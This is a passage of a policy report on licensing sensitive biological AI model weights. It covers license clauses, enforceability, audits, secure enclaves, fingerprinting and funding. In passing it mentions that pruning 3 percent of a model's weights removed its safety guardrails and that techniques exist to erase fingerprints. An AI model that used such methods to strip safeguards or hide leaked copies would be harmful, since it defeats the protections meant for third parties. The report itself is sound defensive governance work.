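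All of this takes staff, and many developers of biological models are small academic groups with high turnover. They may also see little reason to manage access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, says that these committees reward openly released code and weights, and that most wouldn't recognize a managed release as a comparable contribution. A shared platform could do the vetting for many developers at once. In February 2026, Yassif wrote for NTI that the organization planned to work with partners on such a platform to demonstrate managed access. Who runs the platform will affect who applies. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that foreign researchers might find it hard to take part if the US government ran it. One said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves at all, for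 fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

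## What the license obliges the holder to do, and whether it can be enforced

Qualification covers only what an applicant is like when it applies, so the license has to cover everything after that, including new staff, new projects, a change of owner, and what happens when the licensee no longer needs the weights. Google DeepMind's terms for two biological models are real examples of such a license, although the company seems to have written both mainly to keep commercial users out.

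The two models are AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome, which predicts how stretches of DNA regulate genes. AlphaFold 3's weights became available on November 11, 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The table compares Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) with the clauses the licensor of a sensitive model would want.

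| Clause | What the licensor wants to prevent | AlphaGenome's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Harmful or undeclared projects | Noncommercial work by noncommercial organizations, plus journalism; no clinical use |
| Onward sharing | Weights reaching people nobody has checked | Allowed, with the terms attached; private recipients must be noncommercial |
| Safeguards | Removal of refusals, filters or watermarks | No attempts to override safety filters |
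| Fine-tuning | New dangerous skills | Allowed; modified files must carry a notice |
| Security standards | Theft | None |
| Incident reporting | Learning of a leak too late | None |
| Subcontractors | A leak through a hosting company or contractor | No separate clause, but holders must not let others break the use restrictions |
| Expiry | Forgotten copies | No fixed date; Google can end the license at any time |
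| Proof of deletion | A copy kept after the license ends | Immediate deletion, without proof |

### Permitted uses and onward sharing

A license can list the uses it permits or the uses it prohibits. Public terms for AI models rely heavily on prohibitions. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) found that the large developers ban much the same things, such as illegal activity, impersonation and harm to minors. Prohibitions are reasonable for a model with millions of users, but they are the weaker choice for a sensitive model with 20 licensees, because the licensor has to foresee every harmful use and then prove that one of them happened. If the license instead permits a single gene therapy project at a single laboratory, any other use is a breach, whether or not it was harmful. Carter and Butchello already want developers to see a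 specific project before releasing a level 4 tool, so the license could attach the plan that the applicant submitted.

Google's two sets of terms differ most on sharing. Holders of the AlphaGenome weights may pass them to another noncommercial organization, or publish them, as long as they include the terms. They may not give the weights directly to a company, but Google DeepMind accepts that a company may get them through a scientific publication or an open-source release. After two or three transfers, Google no longer knows who holds the model, so in practice this is closer to open release than to a weight license.

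Google DeepMind allows holders of the AlphaFold 3 weights to share them only within their own organization, and nobody may use a copy that didn't come directly from Google. Universities apply these terms differently. Monash University in Australia installs the software and reference data on its cluster but has researchers obtain the weights themselves, so that they understand the legal limits. It recommends legal advice for any project that may have commercial interests. Arizona State University stopped keeping a central copy because of the terms, according to *Alphafold 3 Usage on Sol*. The University of York has users agree to the terms on a form and then adds them to an access group within a day, which suggests that users share one copy.

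York's arrangement looks like the best of these for a sensitive model. Each user agrees to the terms personally, but the university has only one copy to guard instead of dozens. However, a leak is harder to trace to a person. Google puts a unique identifier in each AlphaFold 3 file, tied to one request form, and keeps time-stamped records of the download so that it can investigate violations. If 40 people share one file, the identifier can trace a leak only to the university, and identifying the person depends on the university's own login records.

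Carter and Butchello would vary the sharing rule by risk level. An open-source license such as the MIT license may be enough at level 1. At level 2, holders could pass the tool only to identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they couldn't pass it on at all. The level 2 rule relies on every licensee to vet new users, and nobody checks that they do it properly. That seems tolerable only for a low-risk tool.

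### Safeguards and fine-tuning

Carter and Butchello suggest a clause that obliges holders of any tool with built-in safeguards, such as screening systems or watermarks, to keep those safeguards in place. A licensee can still remove them on its own machines, which the licensor doesn't monitor. But the clause makes removal a breach in itself, and removal is often easier to prove than misuse because it changes the model's files, while a harmful request may leave no trace.

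California's AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, requires a developer that licenses a generative AI system to include a clause obliging the licensee to preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled the marking, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. Because this duty depends on the developer's knowledge, a developer that never checks may never have to revoke a license.

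A clause that forbids only "fine-tuning" misses other ways to alter or copy a model. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which pruning (deleting) 3 percent of a model's weights removed its safety guardrails with no further training, so a licensee could do this without breaking the clause. The clause may also miss distillation, training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, because the new model may share none of the original's weights. Google's AlphaGenome terms cover distillation by defining a derivative to include any model built by transferring patterns from the weights or outputs so that it performs similarly. Its AlphaFold 3 terms forbid using the outputs to train similar structure-prediction models. Google was probably thinking of competitors, but a licensor worried about misuse needs much the same wording.

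Many licensees want the weights so that they can adapt the model, and a complete ban on changes would prevent this. As a compromise, the license could permit fine-tuning only on datasets it names, and require the licensee to repeat the developer's safety tests afterward and report the results. A virology group would then need permission to add its own collection of dangerous sequences. Repeating the tests might reveal some of the safeguards that the licensee weakened by accident.

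### Security, incidents and subcontractors

Google's AlphaGenome license has no clause on storing the weights or responding to their theft. This makes sense for a model that holders may publish anyway. For a level 3 or 4 model, the licensor could write its qualification criteria into the contract as continuing duties. A licensee that applied with an outside security certificate would then have to renew it every year and tell the licensor if an investor bought a large stake.

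The deadline for reporting a theft should be shortest for small models. Over a 100-megabit connection, a one-gigabyte file, roughly the size of AlphaFold 3's weights, takes about 80 seconds to download. A 3.6-terabyte file, the estimated size of GPT-4's, would take more than three days. A report within 24 hours could therefore interrupt the spread of a large language model, but a small biological model might be on a hundred machines before anyone had reported the theft.

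Licensors also have to avoid punishing licensees for honest reporting. A university that expects to lose its license for reporting a missing laptop has a good reason to assume the laptop will turn up and not report it. Licensors could promise not to terminate a license over a loss that the licensee reports promptly, unless the licensee was reckless, and reserve the harshest consequences for concealment.

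Many licensees will have another company run their servers, and the licensor may have no contract with that company. Without one, the licensor can't sue the hosting company for breach of contract if one of its technicians copies the weights. The usual solution is to make the licensee as liable for its subcontractors as it is for its own staff. For a sensitive model, the licensor might also want each subcontractor to sign a short undertaking directly with it.

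### Expiry and deletion

An end date gives the licensor a regular occasion to check whether the project still exists, who has access, and who now owns the company. The AlphaGenome license has no end date, but Google can terminate it at any time. Google can also change the terms, usually with 14 days' notice, and holders who disagree must stop using the model. A company that had built a drug discovery program around a model would be unlikely to accept this, so a negotiated license will probably limit termination to listed causes. The licensor of a sensitive model should at least keep the right to suspend use while it investigates a problem.

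Scientists can reasonably object to expiry, because someone may need to reproduce their results years later. The licensor could answer this by archiving each version and rerunning old predictions on request.

When Google terminates an AlphaGenome license, the holder must immediately delete every copy in its possession or control, but it doesn't have to show that it has done so. No one can prove that no copy remains, and because of backups, even an honest holder can't be certain it has deleted them all. A stricter license could require an inventory of the machines and backups that held the weights, and a certificate of deletion signed by a senior officer. The certificate is useful mainly because signing a false one is a separate wrong, possibly fraud, by an identifiable person. Technical checks can provide stronger evidence than a signature, but they also have gaps.

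### Signatures and templates

People accept the AlphaGenome terms by using the weights, and in doing so confirm that they are authorized, "either explicitly or implicitly", to act for their organization. It is doubtful whether a doctoral student can commit a university to paying Google's legal costs by downloading a file. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could require a signature instead of a click at levels 3 and 4. A signature from whoever handles the organization's contracts would largely remove the doubt. Someone senior would also have seen the security clause before the computing staff had to comply with it.

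Developers have to write most of the license terms from scratch. Carter and Butchello found that no templates or standard licensing agreements exist for biological AI tools, though several people they interviewed wanted them. A small foundation that shares biological datasets told them that one standard agreement often didn't meet its data contributors' needs, and that developing a suitable strategy took significant time and legal fees. Organizations that gather tools from several outside developers must also comply with a different license for each. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for templates at each risk level, which would save many small laboratories from each paying for similar legal work.

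*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes licensing open models under a revised version of the Apache license, a common open-source license, with an acceptable use policy attached as an exhibit. It is written for public releases to unknown recipients, so it would give a licensor of sensitive models some useful definitions but no security or deletion clause.

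### Whether anyone owns the weights

Developers often enforce software licenses through copyright. Anyone who copies a protected program without permission infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to a license. If copyright also protected weights, a licensor could sue a stranger who downloaded a leaked copy and demand that websites remove it. Henderson and Lemley think that copyright probably doesn't protect weights in the US.

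Henderson and Lemley's main argument against copyright in model weights is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office looks for a person who had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements, and it has refused to register images that people made by prompting an image generator. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an automatic process then sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Henderson and Lemley consider this no closer to authorship than prompting. Copyright also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights arguably belong in that category because their function is to turn inputs into outputs.

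Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which courts do protect even though it is also a long string of numbers that hardly anyone can read. They argue that a compiler translates code that programmers wrote by hand, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. They also doubt that weights qualify as a protected compilation of the training data, partly because most developers took the data from other people. A laboratory that trained a model on its own experiments has a better claim to the data, but copyright protects only a creative selection or arrangement of measurements, not the measurements themselves.

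These arguments seem strong, but Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent. Google avoids the issue by licensing "any intellectual property rights we have" in AlphaGenome, without claiming to have any. Even if the courts sided with developers, a licensor could sue for infringement only over limits tied directly to the copyright, such as limits on copying. A duty to report a theft would still be an ordinary contractual promise.

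### Contracts, trade secrets and strangers

The licensor can sue a licensee that breaks the promises it made in return for the weights, even if copyright doesn't protect them. Enforcement is complicated by preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state law that grants equivalent rights. Some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows, while others will. Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to weaken restrictions on copying in particular. This would affect the ban on onward sharing, which is probably the most important clause in a weight license. Duties to encrypt a disk or report a theft should be safer, since copyright law has no equivalent.

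The more serious weakness is that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a licensee's employee posts the weights online and a stranger downloads them, the licensor can sue the licensee, but it has no contractual claim to the stranger's copy or to any copies made from it.

Trade-secret law fills part of this gap. In the US, it protects information that is valuable because other people don't know it, whether or not a human wrote it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. People who signed nothing can also be liable if they acquire or use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone stole it or disclosed it in breach of a duty. A person who downloads a file advertised as the leaked weights of a restricted model would have trouble denying that they had reason to know. Trade-secret claims have also mostly survived the preemption objection, because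 they rest on a breach of confidence and not just on copying.

This protection disappears once the information is generally known. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, the body that licenses the encryption on DVDs sued people who had posted a program for breaking it. In 2004 a California appeals court rejected a preliminary injunction because the program had spread so widely that the information in it was probably no longer secret. Weights that had been on file-sharing networks for months could easily lose protection in the same way. Trade-secret law also doesn't stop anyone from training an equivalent model independently.

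A developer can hardly call leaked weights secret if it lets holders publish them, as Google does with AlphaGenome. Its case is much stronger if it licensed the weights to only a few holders and bound each to confidentiality and a security standard. A license for a sensitive model should therefore describe the weights as confidential information and not rely on copyright language borrowed from software. Henderson and Lemley don't expect much help from other US laws, such as those against computer hacking or against bypassing copy protection.

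### Why public terms failed with Llama

The license for Meta's Llama models is the best-known example of one that seems to have failed. Özcan and colleagues report that someone allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes, although the license explicitly prohibited this. Meta had cited its terms in comments to NTIA in March 2024, pointing out that its use policy for Llama 2 banned specific high-risk uses.

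To enforce the ban, Meta would have needed to identify the users, show that they had accepted the terms, and find a court with power over them. A Chinese military institute is unlikely to obey an order from a California judge. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown requests over unofficial copies of its Llama model, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its terms on responsible use, despite clear evidence of violations. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the operators of websites that used altered open models to make nonconsensual intimate images, but the suit was brought under California's business code, not a developer's license.

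Public terms are weak partly because it is often unclear whether anyone agreed to them. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in January 2026. Only 106 had a use policy that was mentioned in their documentation. More than 60 percent had permissive open-source licenses, which grant such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with them. Alibaba published a usage policy for its Qwen models but didn't mention it in their documentation or licenses. US courts are generally skeptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. Even binding terms are of little use to a developer that can't see who is breaking them.

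A negotiated license with a known company avoids most of these problems. An authorized person has signed it, so the company can't plausibly claim it never saw the terms. The license can name the governing law and the court. The company has an address, assets and a reputation, and it probably wants access to the next model. The licensor knows where the weights are supposed to be and may have the right to inspect them. If the weights reach a foreign army anyway, the licensor can't do much about the army, but it can sue the licensee that lost them if it can show whose copy leaked. An identifier like the one in AlphaFold 3 files would help show that.

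It is harder to enforce a license against a government than against a company. In its AlphaGenome terms, Google does not specify which law or courts apply to government users outside the US federal government. It also does not require any user to cover Google's costs if that user is legally exempt from doing so. A licensor dealing with a state laboratory may have to rely more on the government's wish to keep receiving new models than on the courts.

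### Remedies before and after a leak

Termination is the simplest remedy because the licensor can do it without going to court. It ends the licensee's permission to use the model and usually its access to future versions. But a licensee that ignores the termination notice still has a working model, so termination is most effective against organizations that want to stay on good terms with the licensor. Google makes termination a little stronger by requiring every AlphaGenome user to confirm that Google has never terminated their access for breaking its terms, so anyone it has excluded would have to lie to regain access.

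In the AlphaGenome terms, Google reserves the right to seek an injunction against an actual or threatened breach without proving that it has lost money. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys risks punishment for contempt. Not having to prove a loss matters for a free model, whose owner may have none, though a judge still decides whether to grant the injunction. To allow for breaches that take a long time to surface, the terms also let either side sue until two years after it knew, or should have known, about the problem, if that is later than the normal legal deadline.

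Damages compensate the licensor for its own loss, but most of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, called liquidated damages. US courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to calculate, but not if it is a punishment. A licensor that earns $500,000 a year from each of 20 licensees could lose $10 million a year if a leak made the model free to everyone, so it could defend an agreed sum of about that size. Google charges nothing for AlphaFold 3 and would find $10 million much harder to justify. Victims would have to bring their own claims. If they sued the licensor, an indemnity like the one in the AlphaGenome terms would pass the cost to the licensee that broke the rules, assuming it could pay.

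How much these remedies help after a leak depends mostly on how fast the licensor acts. In the first hours or days, a court can order the licensee to disconnect its machines and preserve its logs, and can order anyone known to have a copy to delete it while the weights still count as secret. Hosting sites may also remove the file voluntarily, whether or not copyright protects it. Once anonymous users in several countries are exchanging the file, no injunction will reach them all. Terminating the license then protects only the next version of the model, but it is still worth doing if the licensee's poor security caused the leak. The licensor can also still seek damages, but they don't bring back any copies. The prospect of damages does more to prevent misuse beforehand, because a licensee that could face a $10 million claim has a reason to spend more on guarding the weights.

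## Monitoring and auditing weights on the licensee's machines

A licensor can act on a breach only if it learns of one. It may discover a theft when the weights appear on a website, but harmful use by a licensee's own staff usually shows only in their prompts and the model's answers. Many licensees want the weights so that nobody outside can see those exchanges. A drug company, for example, doesn't want a supplier to know which molecules it is studying. In the doctoral thesis *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, South (2025) finds that, in AI generally, the records that let someone trace a harm to its source are often the ones users want to keep private.

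Companies now advertise the absence of monitoring as an advantage. In May 2026 the computer maker Dell promoted partnerships under which OpenAI, Google, Mistral and others would offer their leading models on customers' own servers. ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, said the benefit was getting the latest models without giving the models' owners access to the customer's data. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose hardware protects the weights, Google's Gemini 3.0 was already available this way in preview. In a published design for such installations, NVIDIA argues that hosted access protects the model's owner, open weights protect the customer, and its own approach protects both. This comparison leaves out third parties, and a licensor of a sensitive model worries mainly about what the customer might do to them.

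### What the licensor can observe

| What the licensor wants to know | Plain download | Secure enclave on the licensee's machines | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is running | Only if the licensee reports it | Each time the enclave requests a key | Always |
| Which software runs it | Only by inspection | The hardware reports it before each key release | Always |
| Who uses it | The licensee's records | The licensee's records | Account names |
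| How much they use it | The licensee's records | A usage count, if the enclave's program sends one | Every request |
| What they ask | The licensee's logs, if it shares them | The licensee's logs, if it shares them | Requests and answers, unless the host has given up access |

The licensor gets almost everything it knows about the users from the licensee, whether the licensee has a plain download or an enclave. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which sets out who controls what in an enclave installation, the model's owner gets no access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs.

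A reviewer has to see a model's output together with the user's stated purpose, and once the weights are on the licensee's machines, only the licensee can do that. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a researcher who registered to develop influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The host's software flags them, and a reviewer clears them because they fit the project. If a user who registered to study mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the reviewer would investigate.

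Hosted access doesn't always provide this view either. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, offers a hosted enclave where nobody, including Cohere, is supposed to be able to read the prompts. Cohere's *Security Model* lists what remains visible: the timing and size of requests, and which model the customer calls. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch something similar by mid-2027 at about 70 percent. If that happens, hosting will lose some of its advantage over a weight license. Timing and volume are still useful, since some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even the number or pattern of queries could reveal unusual use. This data would expose a customer who sends 50,000 requests over a weekend, but it wouldn't expose one who needs only a single good design.

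### Audits

An audit clause gives the licensor, or someone acting for it, the right to check what the licensee has done. It should specify which records the licensee must keep and for how long, who may read them, and how much notice an inspector must give.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Requests and answers on the declared machines, and who sent them | Use of a copy on a machine that keeps no logs |
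| Access records | Who logged in, opened the file or entered the server room | What an authorized person did with the model |
| Inspections | Where the weights are, how the machines are set up, and whether the safeguards are still in place | A copy kept somewhere else, or a change that the licensee reversed before the visit |
| Independent auditors | The contents of logs that the licensor may not read | Anything missing from the records they receive |

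Usage logs contain the most information, but they are usually too long to read in full. Suppose a licensee's staff send 100,000 requests a year, and 20 of them serve a forbidden project. An auditor who reads 1,000 requests at random has about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 20. To raise that to 95 percent, the auditor would have to read about 14,000. Software could screen the whole log and pass on the suspicious entries, but Feldman and colleagues report that current tools can't reliably determine from a biological sequence whether it is dangerous. The auditor would do better to compare the log with the project plan attached to the license, looking for work outside the plan.

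The licensee runs the machines, so it could edit the logs. To guard against this, the licensee could send the licensor a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if the log changes. The licensor can learn practically nothing about the requests from the hash. An auditor who later visits the site can recompute the hash from the stored log and check that it matches. A match shows that nobody altered the log after the licensee sent the hash, but not that the log was complete to begin with. To check for gaps, the auditor could compare the number of logged requests with how long the processors were busy.

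South's thesis uses a more ambitious technique, the zero-knowledge proof, to verify test results for models whose weights stay secret. Such a proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a licensee could use these proofs to show that every request had passed an agreed filter, though this would take a lot of computation for a large model.

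Inspections are better at finding poor security than at catching deliberate cheating. If a licensee keeps an undeclared copy on one of its servers for three months, a single unannounced visit at a random time of year has a 25 percent chance of falling within those months, and four visits have about a 68 percent chance of at least one doing so. Even then, the inspector has to look at the right server. With two weeks' notice, a dishonest licensee can move the copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes limits on AI training, likens such checks to tax audits, which examine past accounts. The comparison suggests that a licensee should have to keep its logs for several years, so that an inspector who arrives after the copy has gone may still find evidence of it.

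An independent auditor can resolve part of the conflict over confidentiality. The auditor reads the logs under a duty of secrecy and tells the licensor only whether the licensee complied. Both sides need a reason to trust the auditor, because the licensee is exposing its research and the licensor is relying on the auditor to recognize a suspicious virology project. An auditor whom the licensee chooses and pays has a motive to be lenient, so the licensor should at least approve the choice.

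### Secure enclaves and key release

A secure enclave lets the licensor check some facts without relying on the licensee's records. A computer needs the weights in readable form to run the model, because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are too immature for models of this size, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An enclave confines the readable copy to protected memory.

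NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the Pattern Labs guide describe much the same procedure:

1. The licensor encrypts the weights and builds the program that will run them. It sends both to the licensee but keeps the decryption key on a key server.
2. The licensor registers the measurements it expects, which are hashes of the approved program, the firmware and the security settings.
3. The licensee starts the program inside the enclave, and the hardware measures what has loaded.
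4. The program requests the key, and the key server replies with a random number that it uses only once.
5. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a new public key. This step is called attestation. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
6. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with the registered ones. It refuses the request if it finds unexpected firmware, say, or a disabled security feature.
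7. If everything matches, the server encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can open it. The program then decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

When the license ends, the licensor removes the licensee's enclave from the approved list, and the key server refuses the enclave's next request for the key. The licensee still has the encrypted file but can't use it. This is much better evidence than a signed certificate of deletion, because it doesn't depend on the licensee's honesty. The license should still require deletion, since a thief could steal the encrypted file and keep it for years in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

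Withholding the key stops a running program only if the licensor wrote the program to request a fresh key at regular intervals and shut down without one. A 30-day interval could let a licensee keep using the model for up to 30 days after termination, but if the interval is one day, a network fault could leave a hospital without its model by the next morning. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, the model's owner decides when to retire old keys, so the two parties should settle the timing in the contract.

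Routine maintenance can cut off an honest licensee too. A new driver or firmware version changes the measurements, and the key server will refuse the updated machine until someone tests and registers the new version. A licensee that depends on the model should ask for a deadline on these approvals. Otherwise its staff will have to choose between installing a security update and keeping the model running.

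The location of the key server also matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone other than the model's owner who controls the server, and is restricted only by software policies, may be able to decrypt the weights. They advise owners to log every use of the key and to withdraw access from any retired version of the enclave program, especially one with a known flaw. For particularly risky models, the owner could keep the key server disconnected until an enclave needs to start.

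### The cost in speed

Published measurements of how much an enclave slows a language model range from almost nothing to more than a third. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 chip processed 4 to 8 percent less text with protection on, and that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) called the added delay on an H100 negligible for models as large as Qwen-32B. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays of about 21 percent for the small model Mistral-7B and 27 to 30 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

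Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain much of this spread in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. On the newer B200 chip, each instruction from the main processor to the graphics chip takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on, because it travels through an encrypted channel. They built a test program that sends about 181 instructions for each step of output. Protection made each step take 2.4 times as long when the program sent the instructions one at a time, but only 4 percent longer when it bundled them together. With real models, protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent in well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent in standard set-ups.

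A fixed overhead per instruction matters most when each instruction does little work. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at each step, which may be why it slowed so much more than Qwen-32B, although the two teams' software may also have differed. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200 chip, where the slowdown shrank as batches and inputs grew. Attestation itself adds little delay. In *OpenPcc* (2026), a system for serving language models from enclaves, attestation added a few milliseconds per request when the system reused a recent check.

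Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have an interest in reporting a low figure. But their method is sound because they ran each test twice on the same machine and changed only the protection. They measured speed and did not test whether the protection keeps anyone out.

A licensee that needs 100 chips without an enclave would need about 103 at a 3 percent performance loss and 143 at a 30 percent loss. The licensor can save its licensees a lot of money by properly tuning the program it supplies. Laboratories without recent graphics chips could use protected Intel processors instead. Chrapek and colleagues ran versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters inside these processors and found that they can be cheaper or more secure than protected graphics chips. A one-gigabyte biological model should be much easier to run this way.

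### What an enclave leaves to trust

NVIDIA and Cohere both exclude some physical attacks on the hardware from the threats their enclaves are meant to stop. That may be acceptable when the machine is in a cloud company's guarded data center and the customer is elsewhere. But under a weight license, the licensor is guarding against the licensee, who often keeps the machine in its own building and has unlimited time alone with it. An enclave should still stop a careless administrator from leaking the weights or an employee from copying them to a portable drive, but it is weaker protection against a licensee with a government's resources. A report by the research organization RAND, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, recommends enclaves for models that state-backed thieves might target, but only if the enclaves are protected against physical attack.

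The licensee also has to trust the licensor, whose program handles all of the licensee's confidential data. NVIDIA warns that an enclave gives no protection if the model's owner supplies a malicious program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code. Each party can then compile the code itself and check that the result is identical to the program in the enclave.

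This arrangement allows a compromise on monitoring. The licensor could put a screening program inside the enclave, next to the model, to examine every request and answer. The program would send the licensor only a daily count of flagged requests and keep the details for the licensee's biosafety officer or an independent auditor. The licensee could read the code to confirm that the program sends nothing else out. If the licensee removed the program, the measurements would change and the key server would refuse to release the key. An influenza laboratory would trigger flags all day, so the count would mean little unless someone on site investigated them. Still, the licensor would know that screening was running, which it can't know when the licensee simply downloads the weights.

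Enclaves work better for licensees that want to run a model than for those that want to change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss only running a finished model. Fine-tuning inside an enclave is possible if the licensor's program supports it. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent when training on eight protected chips, which most licensees could probably accept. But researchers who want to examine and alter a model's internals need readable weights, and their licensor has to rely on audits and fingerprints.

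### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a hidden mark in one licensee's copy of the weights. It can show whose copy leaked, but it doesn't prevent leaks. Each AlphaFold 3 file contains such an identifier, and a Mistral model that leaked in 2024 carried a watermark. An identifier stored in the file may not survive ordinary changes to the file, so researchers have tried to put the mark into the model's behavior.

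In a common method for tracing leaked language models, the licensor invents a secret set of odd questions and answers for each licensee, adjusts that licensee's copy until it gives those answers, and records who received which set. The licensor also checks that the copy still performs normally on standard tests. If a suspicious model appears online, the licensor asks it every licensee's questions to see whose planned answers it gives. *EditMF* (2025) measures the result as a "fingerprint success rate", the share of secret questions that the model still answers as planned.

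Whoever has the leaked copy may have changed it, perhaps without thinking of the fingerprint. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning has been the main test of whether a fingerprint lasts. Researchers also test compression, pruning and merging (averaging the weights of two models). *EditMF* tests merges in which the marked model contributes 10, 50 or 90 percent. *CTCC* (2025), which hides its mark in a pattern across several conversation turns, tests fine-tuning on three public datasets of about 6,000 to 52,000 examples.

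Whether a mark survives depends on the mark and on how the model is changed. In the *CTCC* experiments, a rival method called ProFlingo survived merging and fine-tuning better than pruning. The survey also describes techniques designed to erase one family of fingerprints while keeping the model useful. A licensor should therefore test its mark against the changes its licensees are likely to make, and expect a determined thief to have some chance of removing it.

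A fingerprint can still be useful after fine-tuning has removed most of it. Suppose each of 20 licensees has ten secret questions, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planned answer to any one of them. After heavy fine-tuning, a leaked copy gives the planned answer to only three of one licensee's questions. The chance that an unrelated model would match three or more questions from any of the 20 sets is about 1 in 400,000. This assumes that accidental matches are independent, which the licensor can check by trying the questions on other models.

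Much of this research was designed to let a developer prove that a stolen model is its own, but tracing a leak to one licensee raises further problems. The licensor knows the secret answers, so an accused licensee could claim that the licensor leaked the copy or trained the answers into another model. Depositing the questions with a neutral party before delivery would show that the licensor didn't invent them afterward, but the licensor would still need good security records to show that the leak didn't start on its own servers. The licensor can test only the models it can reach, so it may never find a thief who uses the weights privately.

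*EditMF* and *CTCC* are both about language models. A trick question won't work on a model that predicts protein structures, so its licensor would need another kind of mark, perhaps an unusual prediction for a made-up protein. The licensor would also have to show that the mark doesn't affect real research.

### Networks the licensor can't reach

Monitoring is hardest when the licensee runs the model on a classified or air-gapped network (one with no outside connection), as Los Alamos does with Venado. The licensor receives no logs or usage counts, and its key server can't exchange messages with the enclave. The licensor's auditors need security clearances to enter, and even cleared auditors may not be allowed to report what they find.

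The licensee could run a key server inside the network, but then it would control its own permission to use the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues list "offline licensing" among their proposed controls on AI chips. For a weight license, a courier could bring in a signed permission every few months, and the hardware would stop running the model when the permission expired. The licensor would regain the power to end the license without seeing any of the licensee's work. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require changes to hardware, are not ready for use. A military user may also refuse to depend on a model that a company can switch off by not renewing the permission.

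The licensor therefore has to rely mostly on the licensee's own oversight. Feldman and colleagues don't rely on institutions alone because an institution normally sees little of what its staff do on someone else's servers. A laboratory that runs the model itself doesn't have that problem, because it can log every request and compare it with the user's assigned project, just as an outside host would. But nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether it does so, or whether its managers approve of any misuse.

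The license can make this oversight more credible by separating duties. The office that reviews the logs shouldn't report to the head of the research program that uses the model. A cleared inspector from another part of the government could check that office's work once a year and give the licensor a short unclassified statement. In it, the inspector might report how many people have access, whether every copy is accounted for, whether the safeguards are still in place, and whether any reportable incidents have occurred. None of this information should reveal what the researchers are studying.

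Isolation helps the licensor in one way, because a thief can't copy the weights over the internet and would have to carry them out of a guarded building. A fingerprint works without a connection, so the licensor could still trace a copy that got out. Neither helps if the government that holds the weights decides to misuse them. The licensor has to consider that possibility before delivering the weights, and should refuse a licensee it wouldn't trust without monitoring.

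## Who pays, and how funding can be made a condition

Vetting applicants, negotiating contracts and inspecting server rooms all cost money, and the developer usually has to pay. A developer that can't afford to may publish its model openly, because websites like Hugging Face distribute files for free. Money also affects whether developers and licensees follow the rules. A research funder can refuse to pay for a model unless the developer restricts access, and a licensee with a lot to lose has more reason to guard the weights.

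### What managed access costs

For the NTI framework, Carter and Butchello studied six organizations that had set up or were considering managed access to biological data or AI tools. The case studies contain no dollar figures, but they show what the organizations had to pay for and where they struggled.

| Organization | What it restricts | Costs and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Small international organization | Data and a tool for testing whether DNA companies' screening catches AI-designed sequences | Staff time already spent, more time for each user it checks, and possible legal fees for user agreements and export controls |
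| Small foundation | Datasets for training biological AI tools | Legal fees, continuing hosting fees, and keeping track of different contributors' terms |
| US national laboratory (biodefense) | Data, software and generative design systems | No difficulty with staff, computing or legal support |
| International vaccine collaboration | Virology databases and models | Rules that work across countries, and its own legal liability as a funder |
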